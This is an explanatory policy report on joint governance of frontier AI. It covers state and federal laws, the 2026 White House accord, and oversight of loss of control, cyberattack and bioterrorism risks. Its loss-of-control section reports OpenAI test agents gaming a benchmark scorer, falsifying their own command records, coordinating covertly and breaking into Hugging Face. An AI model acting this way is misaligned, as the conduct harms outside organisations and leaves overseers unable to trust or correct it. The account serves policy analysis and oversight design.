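# Joint Governance of Frontier AI by Governments and Companies

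## What joint governance of frontier AI means

Joint governance of frontier AI means that governments and the companies that build the most capable AI models share oversight of those models. For example, officials might write a safety standard while company staff run the tests, or a company might write its own safety plan while a state agency punishes departures from it. Advocates propose joint governance mainly to protect against AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and against loss of control over AI systems.

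How to split the work is still an open question in the United States, where most of these companies have their headquarters. In autumn 2026, many industry leaders said governments could play a crucial role in supervising development. But as AP reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), it is unclear what that would look like in practice or how much oversight the companies would accept.

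### Frontier models and their developers

A foundation model is an AI model, such as the large language models behind chatbots, that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models at a given time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) adds the condition that the model *could* have dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. The definition uses "could" because many of the precautions the paper recommends have to start before anyone knows what a model can do. It also excludes narrow systems, such as a model built to search for toxic molecules. Such a model may be very dangerous, but its builder can foresee the harm, and a targeted law can deal with it.

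Whether a model "could be dangerous" is hard to define in a statute, and Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their wording was too imprecise for regulators to use. Lawmakers have mostly used computing power instead. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning (*California SB 53 September 2025*, AGORA, 2025). The heaviest duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that about five to eight companies meet that threshold, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

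Computing power is a rough proxy for capability, because better data or a cleverer algorithm can produce the same capability from a smaller training run. This is one reason California's Department of Technology must recommend every year, from 2027, whether to change the definition. A House bill to ban superintelligence, described in The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, would set its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure.

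### The stages at which someone can oversee a model

A model's life has four stages that matter for oversight. In training, the developer adjusts the model weights, the numbers that make up the model. An overseer can ask to be notified of a large training run, or ask for a risk assessment before it begins. Internal deployment follows, when the company's own staff use the model, often well before the public hears of it. At release, the developer opens the model to outsiders, either through a service it controls or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. The last stage is use, when customers fine-tune the model, connect it to other software and prompt it in ways its developer never tried.

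Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons why checking each model once, at release, is not enough. First, dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, even after release. Users found, for instance, that language models solve problems better when told to reason step by step. Second, safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable because attackers keep looking for prompts that get round them. Third, models can spread beyond their intended users. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted copies on several websites. Thieves can also take weights before release, and a check at release would miss that danger.

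Lawmakers can easily overlook AI models used only inside the company that develops them. Under California's SB 53, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party, so a model used only internally does not count as deployed. The state's legislators covered part of this gap by requiring large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would go further and have government evaluators test models before both internal deployment and release, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

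### Who performs which function

In *AI Governance at the Frontier*, Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025) analyze governance proposals by asking why to govern, what to govern, who governs and how. For joint governance, the most important question is who governs, and the answer can differ for each of six functions.

Setting standards means deciding what counts as safe enough. In California, each large developer writes and publishes its own safety framework and must follow it. Under the SAFE AI Act, the federal government would set the standards. Testing means measuring what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. The SAFE AI Act would put public evaluators inside the companies, while two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent verification organisations.

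Verification, unlike testing, checks whether the developer did what it promised, for example whether it ran the tests it reported. Martin and Kelly (2026) base their proposal in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* on verification. They argue that limits on development and deployment can take a form that outsiders can audit.

Under California's law, the developer still decides whether to release a model, while all three federal bills would let the government block a dangerous one. Incident response almost has to be shared, since it needs both the company's logs and the state's police. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. At the federal level, Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that President Trump's new AI task force had told developers to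 report incidents. Ownership, the last function, stays with private shareholders in all of these schemes.

The table sets joint governance beside the three arrangements that people most often confuse with it.

| Function | Pure self-regulation | Joint governance | Ordinary regulation | State ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Developer | Developer and officials, in some division | Legislature or agency | State |
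| Testing | Developer or its contractors | Developer, plus public or supervised private examiners | Developer, by the agency's method, or the agency | State |
| Verifying | Developer or its contractors | Public body or supervised auditor | Agency | State, checking itself |
| Deciding on release | Developer | Developer, sometimes subject to a public veto | Developer within the rules, or the agency | State |
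| Responding to incidents | Developer | Developer and officials together | Developer, under agency orders | State |
| Owning | Shareholders | Shareholders | Shareholders | State |

OpenAI's 2023 statement of its approach to frontier risk is a good example of pure self-regulation. The British government had asked for the statement, but Narayanan and colleagues list no public body among the actors involved in the approach. OpenAI's own teams studied the risks and filtered the data, outside testers tested the models at the company's invitation, and a joint OpenAI-Microsoft board decided on deployment.

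Joint governance is harder to distinguish from ordinary regulation, since every regulator depends on companies for information. Governance is joint when the company does some of the overseeing as well as obeying the rules. SB 53 meets this test because the state enforces a safety plan that the developer wrote. If the legislature had written the plan, the law would be much more like a building code.

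There is some expert support for sharing the work. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), an MIT-led study, asked 272 specialists who was responsible for addressing each of 24 AI risks. Developers of general-purpose models and governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies) both received median ratings of 4 to 5 out of 5 for most of the risks. These ratings are little help in deciding how to divide the work, because each one combined an actor's obligation to act, its ability to act and its part in causing the harm. A high score for governments may therefore mean only that they ought to do something.

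### Inspection, veto and ownership

Government control over a model comes in three degrees. Inspection lets officials, or people they appoint, examine the model and the developer's records. A veto also lets them forbid a training run or a release. Direction or ownership lets them decide what the developer builds, either by giving orders or because the state owns the company. Some measures fall in between, such as soft nationalisation, in which state control grows gradually while the shares stay in private hands.

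As written, American policy in 2026 lets the government inspect advanced models but not block their release. TechTarget reported an executive order under which developers voluntarily give the government early access to these models, and according to The Standard, Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release. In practice, the government may already go further. Hashim and colleagues remark that the MONITOR Act, which would require official approval before each release, would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

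People often treat an argument for one degree of control as if it also supported the next. Suppose a new model finds software flaws faster than any human team. Public agencies know things about military networks and hostile hackers that no company knows, which is a decent argument for having them test the model before it goes on sale. That argument doesn't settle who should act on the result, because a developer might voluntarily hold the model back if the result is alarming.

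Justifying a veto also requires showing that the developer would probably release the model anyway. Saeri and colleagues give a reason to think it would: a company that slows down for safety bears the competitive disadvantage itself, while the benefit goes to society at large. But this reason does not support government ownership and may even count against it, because states also race one another, and a government that owned the model would have its own rivals to beat and no outside authority to stop it. A case for ownership therefore needs further support, perhaps evidence that officials cannot judge the danger from outside the company, and reason to think the state would run the project more carefully than its current managers do.

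### What counts as a catastrophe

Laws and studies both speak of "catastrophic" risk, and they mean very different things by it. Under SB 53, in AGORA's copy, it is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will play a material part in "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or in property damage or loss above $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

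- gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Summaries tend to make the statute's threshold sound narrower than it is. Brookings, for example, describes it as more than fifty deaths resulting from deployment. The statute also counts serious injuries, so an incident that badly hurt 51 people and killed nobody would qualify, and the risk can come from development, storage or internal use. The statute excludes information that is already publicly accessible in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, as well as lawful activity of the federal government. The last exclusion would matter a good deal if the federal government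 ever ran its own frontier project.

An earlier draft of SB 53 set the threshold at 100 people rather than 50, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. New York's RAISE Act initially set its threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or $1 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An amendment later replaced that term with California's definition, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper says his group borrowed the same thresholds to define a major AI-enabled terrorist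 incident.

The threshold for a developer's duty to report is far lower. In California, a loss of control that injures one person counts as a "critical safety incident". A model's use of deception to get around its developer's monitoring also counts, even if no one is injured, provided that it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, examples of a catastrophe included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to society, such as the global collapse of democracy. The death figure is 20,000 times California's casualty threshold, and the financial figure is 100 times the state's. An incident that killed 60 people would pass California's legal threshold but rank only as "substantial" on the survey's five-point scale, below "severe" and "catastrophic".

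The survey's percentages cannot be used as the chance of a catastrophe in the legal sense. The experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if current practice continued. For weapons and cyberattacks, the average was 21%, falling to 12% if governments and companies made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. The researchers stress that these are averages of personal judgement. No one has checked them against real frequencies. The estimates also depend heavily on the threshold for a catastrophe. Forecasting tournaments that set it at 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030.

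### From the 2023 paper to the calls of 2026

*Frontier AI Regulation* had 24 contributors, from universities, think tanks, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the models then in use did not yet appear to have the dangerous capabilities that concerned them, and they wanted institutions in place before that changed. They proposed three building blocks: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are doing, and a way to make developers comply. They called self-regulation an important first step that was unlikely to be enough. For enforcement, they considered voluntary certification, a supervisory authority with power to punish, and licences for deployment and possibly for development. They warned that a badly balanced regime could stifle innovation or lag behind the technology.

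California and New York have since made much of the reporting mandatory, and the argument in 2026 is mostly about compliance. In September the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, who favours "self-policing". Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have called for standards to keep people in control as superintelligence approaches, and Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause on advanced development and a ban on superintelligence. The three federal bills fall between these positions. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to stop a release, but none had become law by early December. Hashim and colleagues point out that the SAFE AI Act, if passed, would give the Commerce Secretary emergency halting powers almost at once, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

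## Loss of control, cyberattacks and bioterrorism as targets of oversight

Officials need to know which dangers they are looking for before they can use a power to stop a release, like the one the three federal bills propose. Of the three main dangers, cyberattacks and bioterrorism require a person who wants to do harm, whom the model makes more capable, while loss of control can happen without anyone wanting harm. Real break-ins in 2026 provide a good deal of evidence about loss of control and cyberattacks. The evidence on biology consists of one randomised laboratory trial and some written tests.

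### Loss of control

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside what their operators authorised and the operators cannot reliably stop or correct them. Both conditions must hold. If an AI agent, meaning a model that works through a long task by itself with software tools, deletes the wrong folder but stops when its operator tells it to, the operator is still in control. The definition sets no minimum duration, so it covers an episode of a few days as well as the permanent loss that worries people most. In the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), an international committee conceded that the conditions that could trigger such a catastrophe remain poorly understood.

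Harm from an AI agent can begin in its training. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task, an automated grader scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If an agent cheats and the grader misses it, training strengthens the cheating. The developer then connects the agent to tools and gives it hours of computing time. When a task has no honest solution, the agent may use whatever worked in training, including breaking into systems it isn't authorised to access. If nobody is monitoring the agent, the harm can reach outsiders before the developer learns of it.

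The best-documented case dates from July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test that measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that block such work for customers. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

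The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, sent two staff members to OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on July 8, intending to isolate them from one another. Some had an impossible task because the flaw named in their instructions could not produce a working attack. While looking for ways to cheat, these agents found traces of one another in a shared store of software packages and began leaving messages there. By July 13, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the agents ran code inside Hugging Face's live dataset service and downloaded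 four private code repositories.

The impossible tasks seem to have mattered a lot. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents with more computing time were also more likely to end up on the board.

OpenAI described the agents as trying to find or steal the solutions, whereas METR concluded that they were mostly looking for clues about how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answers. But they assumed that the scorer would also read their transcripts, the logs of what they had done, and fail any agent that had got the answers the wrong way. Much of what they did next was an attempt to get round this check. OpenAI had never set one up, so the agents could have submitted their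 answers and passed.

In METR's reading, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined because they expected it to help the group. Of 533 agents active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part. Some agents also tampered with their own records. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those METR examined, an agent ran one command but made it look as if it had run another. All the cases METR detected were small tests with the stated aim of fooling the scorer, but METR could not rule out better-hidden cases.

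The incident clearly meets the first condition for loss of control. Whether it meets the second depends on what OpenAI knew and when. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to how many signals the company had failed to act on, and OpenAI's report supplies the dates:

- On or around May 26, an internal team saw agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission.
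- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run did not have to stop.
- On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the software store. OpenAI closed the gaps it knew of and resumed cyber tests on July 7.
- From July 11 to 13, agents broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it.
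- On July 19 another alert came in, and on July 20 OpenAI connected its agents to the breach.

OpenAI could not correct the agents' behaviour until it noticed it, but once it understood what was happening, it blocked the test within about a day. The attack had already wound down for other reasons. A large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on July 12, which METR could not explain, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. Other agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems until July 19. This can fairly be called a loss of control that lasted most of two weeks before people reversed it.

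#### Poor engineering or machine intent

Many people think it is wrong to describe these events as machines going rogue. Two career specialists in technology and environmental policy, writing in Breakthrough Journal, see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. They say that training rewarded undetected cheating, and that OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks and an almost unlimited computing budget in a badly secured test environment with the usual safeguards off. They add that every high-profile incident has involved models in settings built to test their limits. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

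OpenAI's follow-up experiments give this reading some support. When the company repeated ExploitGym tests with the instructions and software it uses for customers, attempts to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The result is preliminary, and OpenAI has the most to gain from it.

Whether the agents had intentions or only habits hardly matters for the decision to step in. Hugging Face suffered the same intrusion either way, and an official can order a test to stop without settling that question.

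The cause matters much more for the repair. If the cause is a security gap in the test environment, the developer can close it and continue. OpenAI did that on July 5 and 6, and within days the agents had found another way out. If training has rewarded the behaviour, the model will carry it into other environments. OpenAI's review of one training run behind the research model found that probing outside permitted bounds increased as training went on, as did the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) as of security. The Breakthrough Journal account of where the behaviour came from is therefore probably right. But bad training is a harder engineering problem than a security gap, and an overseer who checked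 only the test environment's security would miss it.

The problem is not confined to one company's engineering, and a government tester can evidently lose control of agents too. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, disclosed that agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations while it was testing seven models over 122 runs. A later AISI post examines why Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software they rely on. In AISI's simulations, OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this sort more often than the company's earlier models. One of the investigators of the July breach, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the breach a major warning shot and possibly the last.

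#### What an overseer of agents would need

In July, OpenAI held the agents' records and Hugging Face held the traces of the intrusion. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. The two companies linked the agents to the intrusion three days later, when they compared stolen credentials. A public body that received reports from both companies could have made the link sooner, provided OpenAI had also reported its alerts from May, June and early July. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

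An overseer would also need access that does not depend on the company's goodwill. OpenAI chose the dates METR could examine and could redact non-public information. The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards worked or whether the planned fixes would help. The investigators spent six days on site working with about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of words long. They had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, and admitted that they might not have noticed if it had misled them. They also acknowledged that they had made some drafting decisions partly out of fear of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, though they stood by their conclusions.

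METR praised OpenAI's openness and called the exercise an excellent precedent. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the report's version on the forum LessWrong, was less impressed and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full inquiry should trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and could take months. Unless a public authority requires such an inquiry, it depends on the company volunteering.

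Finally, somebody has to be willing to stop the work. OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. METR had no mandate to check this claim. Even if it is true, an alert does not ensure that anyone will stop the work, since the June alert reached the right people and they let the run continue.

### Cyberattacks

An AI-enabled cyberattack is a deliberate attempt by a person to break into, steal from or disrupt computer systems, in which an AI model does a material part of the work. The Hugging Face breach does not meet this definition because nobody ordered it, although the agents used the same skills.

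An attacker first needs a model that will comply with harmful requests. They can bypass the safeguards of a closed model, which people can reach only through its developer, or download an open-weight model and train away its refusals. They then point the model at a target, and it looks for a weakness, exploits it and moves on to the next machine. The need for skilled labour used to limit how many such operations a group could run. In its report on the July incident, OpenAI advised organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction.

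UK AISI's simulated company network, The Last Ones, is probably the clearest public measure of models' progress at cyberattacks. It has about 20 machines in four sections. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Testers give the model initial access, tell it to attack and let it work until it has used 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). They then count the steps it has completed.

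In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. It failed to finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which imitates a site with industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, tested a month later, finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

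With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%, so the rise from three to six might be partly luck. The first completions of Cooling Tower are better evidence that the newer version was stronger. This improvement came without a new product name, so a regulator who tested each model only once, when it was announced, would have recorded the April score and missed the later gain.

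AISI also estimates how quickly these skills are growing by tracking the length of task, in expert working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI would not say whether a faster trend had begun, and it could hardly have determined this from its tests, because only six tasks take eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

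The simulations are easier than a real attack. Nobody is defending the network, and the usual defensive software is missing. The testers also give the model initial access to the network and do not penalise it for setting off alarms. AISI therefore claimed only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to them, and said it could not tell how the model would perform against good defences.

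Later results narrow that gap but do not close it. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that by July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 had nearly completed all 32 steps. The security lab Irregular then tested GPT-6 Astra on its own set of 226 challenges. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest. Irregular judged in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra was barely better than Sol at evading detection (52% versus 51%).

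The Hugging Face breach is relevant to the same question because the agents got into a technology company's live systems. But there were hundreds of agents, their safeguards were off, and they used credentials that other people had carelessly left on the internet. Hugging Face also eventually detected and removed them. I don't think the breach proves that one criminal with one model could do the same, and Irregular's results suggest that good defences still help a lot.

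Open-weight models are also part of the problem, because they catch up with closed models after a delay. In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put that delay at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks and the older Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones. A full run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either Claude model. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. The computer scientist Stephen Casper told Harvard Gazette that an open-weight model with the cyber skills of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol might arrive by around Christmas. AISI, however, warned that the gap it measured does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps of spring 2026.

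Developers cannot easily avoid the danger by declining to build hacking tools. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks attack skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy.

An overseer of this risk needs to see what happens across companies. A developer can ban a malicious customer but does not see when that customer moves to a rival's model or a downloaded one. It can delay its own release but cannot delay anyone else's, or require a water company to install security updates. Governments can do some of these things, and their security agencies know details of real networks that the simulations leave out. AISI is building harder simulations with active defences, and it works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises organisations on protecting themselves. Defenders have the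 months between a closed model and its open-weight equivalent to prepare, so early test results are most useful to people outside the company that produced them.

### Bioterrorism

Bioterrorism is the deliberate release of a disease-causing organism or a toxin to kill, injure or frighten people for a political or ideological end. AI contributes to it through uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from a model compared with other available tools. A model that only repeats what a textbook or a search engine would have supplied provides no uplift, even if its answer looks alarming.

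An attacker has to choose a biological agent, obtain or make it, produce enough of it and release it. A chatbot can help with planning and troubleshooting failed experiments, but it can't do the laboratory work. Specialised biological models, such as those that design proteins, might help a skilled attacker in other ways. Overseers need to assess how much a chatbot's advice helps someone who still has to do everything else.

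The most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial by the research organisation Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The trial assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models from mid-2025 or the internet alone. Both groups attempted a series of laboratory tasks that together represented the core of making a virus. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with about five in the internet group (6.6%).

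Results from written tests suggest the opposite. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), by Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists answered questions in their own specialities and averaged 22%, even with internet access. OpenAI's o3 scored almost 44% and beat 94% of the experts.

Both findings can be true because the studies measured different things. The virology test involves answering a question about a well-described problem. A novice at a laboratory bench has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it properly, tell good advice from bad, and then carry it out with little practical experience. Both studies used models from about the same time, so the age of the models does not explain the difference.

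The trial is also compatible with more uplift than its headline result implies. So few people finished in either group that it could have detected only a very large effect on completion. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a modest hindrance) to 2.62 (more than a doubling). The trial tested novices, so it provides little evidence about trained biologists, who could do more with expert advice.

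Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026. This is a serious gap, because a regulator using the trial today would be relying on results from models more than a year old. The cyber results show how much can change in that time, but they don't indicate how much has changed in biology, and AISI explicitly warns against applying its cyber findings to other fields. Casper told Harvard Gazette that biological and chemical terrorism is more uncertain than cyber because there is less open research and there has been no major incident so far. He did mention an attack in India in which people had consulted models about harmful compounds such as the poison ricin, though this does not establish whether the answers helped them.

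Developers can reduce the danger by leaving hazardous research out of the training data, training the model to refuse, monitoring conversations and banning suspicious users. Casper thinks these measures work very well together on a closed model. On an open-weight model, developers can use only the first two, and users can undo them. AISI reported in October 2026 that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was effective and selective, but might not survive further training by users. Filtering can also make a model less useful for legitimate virology, because a model that can help with that can probably help with the harmful kind.

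Companies most need the state's help with bioterrorism. A developer has to guess whether someone asking about pathogens is a student, a vaccine researcher or a terrorist. Public authorities know which laboratories are legitimate, the firms that sell genetic material know who is ordering what, and the police may know the suspect. Governments can also commission trials that no company would want to run or publish alone, and keep the dangerous parts secret. Without those trials, an overseer would have little basis for choosing between the reassuring laboratory result and the alarming result from written tests.

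### What experts expect

Policymakers turn to expert opinion when risks can't be measured. Saeri and colleagues surveyed experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which participants answer in several rounds and see anonymous feedback from the others between rounds. TechTarget reported that, even allowing for better precautions, the experts gave five of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. These were dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks (a combined category), environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. A regime built around loss of control, cyberattacks and bioterrorism would not address the last three.

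The survey is a reason to take these risks seriously, but it is a poor way to rank them. It put weapons and cyberattacks in one category, so the results cannot show which of the two worried the experts more. Feedback between rounds draws answers together, so agreement at the end is weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who answered independently. Specialists in AI risk may also be more worried than other people to begin with, and some have a commercial interest in the subject. One participant, Andrew Gamino-Cheong, co-founded a company that sells AI governance software.

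Casper and his colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center carried out a "pre-mortem" of a major AI-enabled terrorist incident, in which they imagined that it had already happened and asked how. They did not quantify the risk, but they concluded that the model involved would probably be either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. Casper expects that some such incident will eventually happen, and judges that credible risks will arrive within months, or a year or two, if they are not here already. The prediction about the type of model is more useful to an overseer than the timing, because it suggests that inspecting only the most careful companies would miss the most likely source of an attack.

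The table sets out who is in a position to notice each risk and when someone could still stop it.

| Risk | Who can see it coming | Stage at which someone can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | The developer, through training records and monitoring of its agents. Outside testers can see it if they have access. Victims see only the intrusion. | Training, by ceasing to reward cheating, and internal testing or deployment, by isolating agents and shutting them down. A check at release comes too late for a case like July's. |
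| Cyberattack | Developers and public testers, through repeated tests of each model version. Security agencies and defenders see live attacks. | Before release for any model. During use, a developer can still block users of a closed model. After the release of open weights, only the targets' own defences remain. |
| Bioterrorism | Developers see suspicious questions, suppliers see orders and police may see suspects. Nobody sees all three without sharing. | Training, by filtering data; release, by limiting access; and use, by blocking users of closed models. Police and suppliers can also intervene while an attacker is gathering materials. |

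## Voluntary commitments between companies and governments

A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise to do something that no law requires. It is the lightest form of joint governance because officials only help choose the terms, while the company does the work and mostly checks its own compliance. The leading current example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on September 29, 2026, ten weeks after OpenAI linked its own agents to the Hugging Face breach.

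### What can make a promise bind

Breaking a voluntary commitment isn't illegal in itself, but customers, staff and investors may leave a company that does so if they find out. Publishing the commitment lets outsiders compare it with what the company does, though most safety work happens out of public view.

A contract is firmer than a voluntary commitment because the other party can enforce it. The US government already makes binding agreements with companies through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for security risks and can negotiate conditions. By law, those conditions must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former CFIUS official applies the same test to the accord and finds that it leaves others to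 create all of those conditions.

Consumer-protection law can also turn a promise into an obligation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that misleads consumers about something that matters to them, including its own safety practices. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an assessment for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) raises the possibility that the FTC could enforce the accord's promises this way. But the promise would have to be specific enough to be false, and the FTC would need evidence that the company had broken it. A company can also avoid enforcement by openly withdrawing a promise before breaking it.

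State law may be a surer way to enforce the accord's promises. California can already punish a large developer for departing from its own published safety framework, so a company could make the promises enforceable in that state by copying them into its framework.

### The four layers of the accord

The accord, formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", fits on one page. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the company signatories were Greg Brockman (president of OpenAI), Elon Musk (xAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Jensen Huang (the chipmaker Nvidia), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta). Amazon's founder and representatives of Microsoft attended the White House meeting, according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026), but neither company signed.

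The first layer is internal controls. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of its wording. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also make sure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. The events of July fit this description. Because this layer covers training, it can apply to models that are never released to the public.

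The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the controls, monitoring and detection work, and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal. OpenAI's unheeded alert in June suggests that such a team needs authority as well as access. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

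In the third layer, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the same controls work as intended. This is narrower than judging whether a model is safe. An auditor could truthfully report that all of a company's alarms work even if the company ignores them or has set them to go off too late.

The accord also sets no rules on auditors' qualifications, independence, testing methods or reporting, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. Companies do not have to publish the audit results, and the government does not choose or approve the auditor, so each company can hire and pay its own. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so the companies may later write some of these rules themselves.

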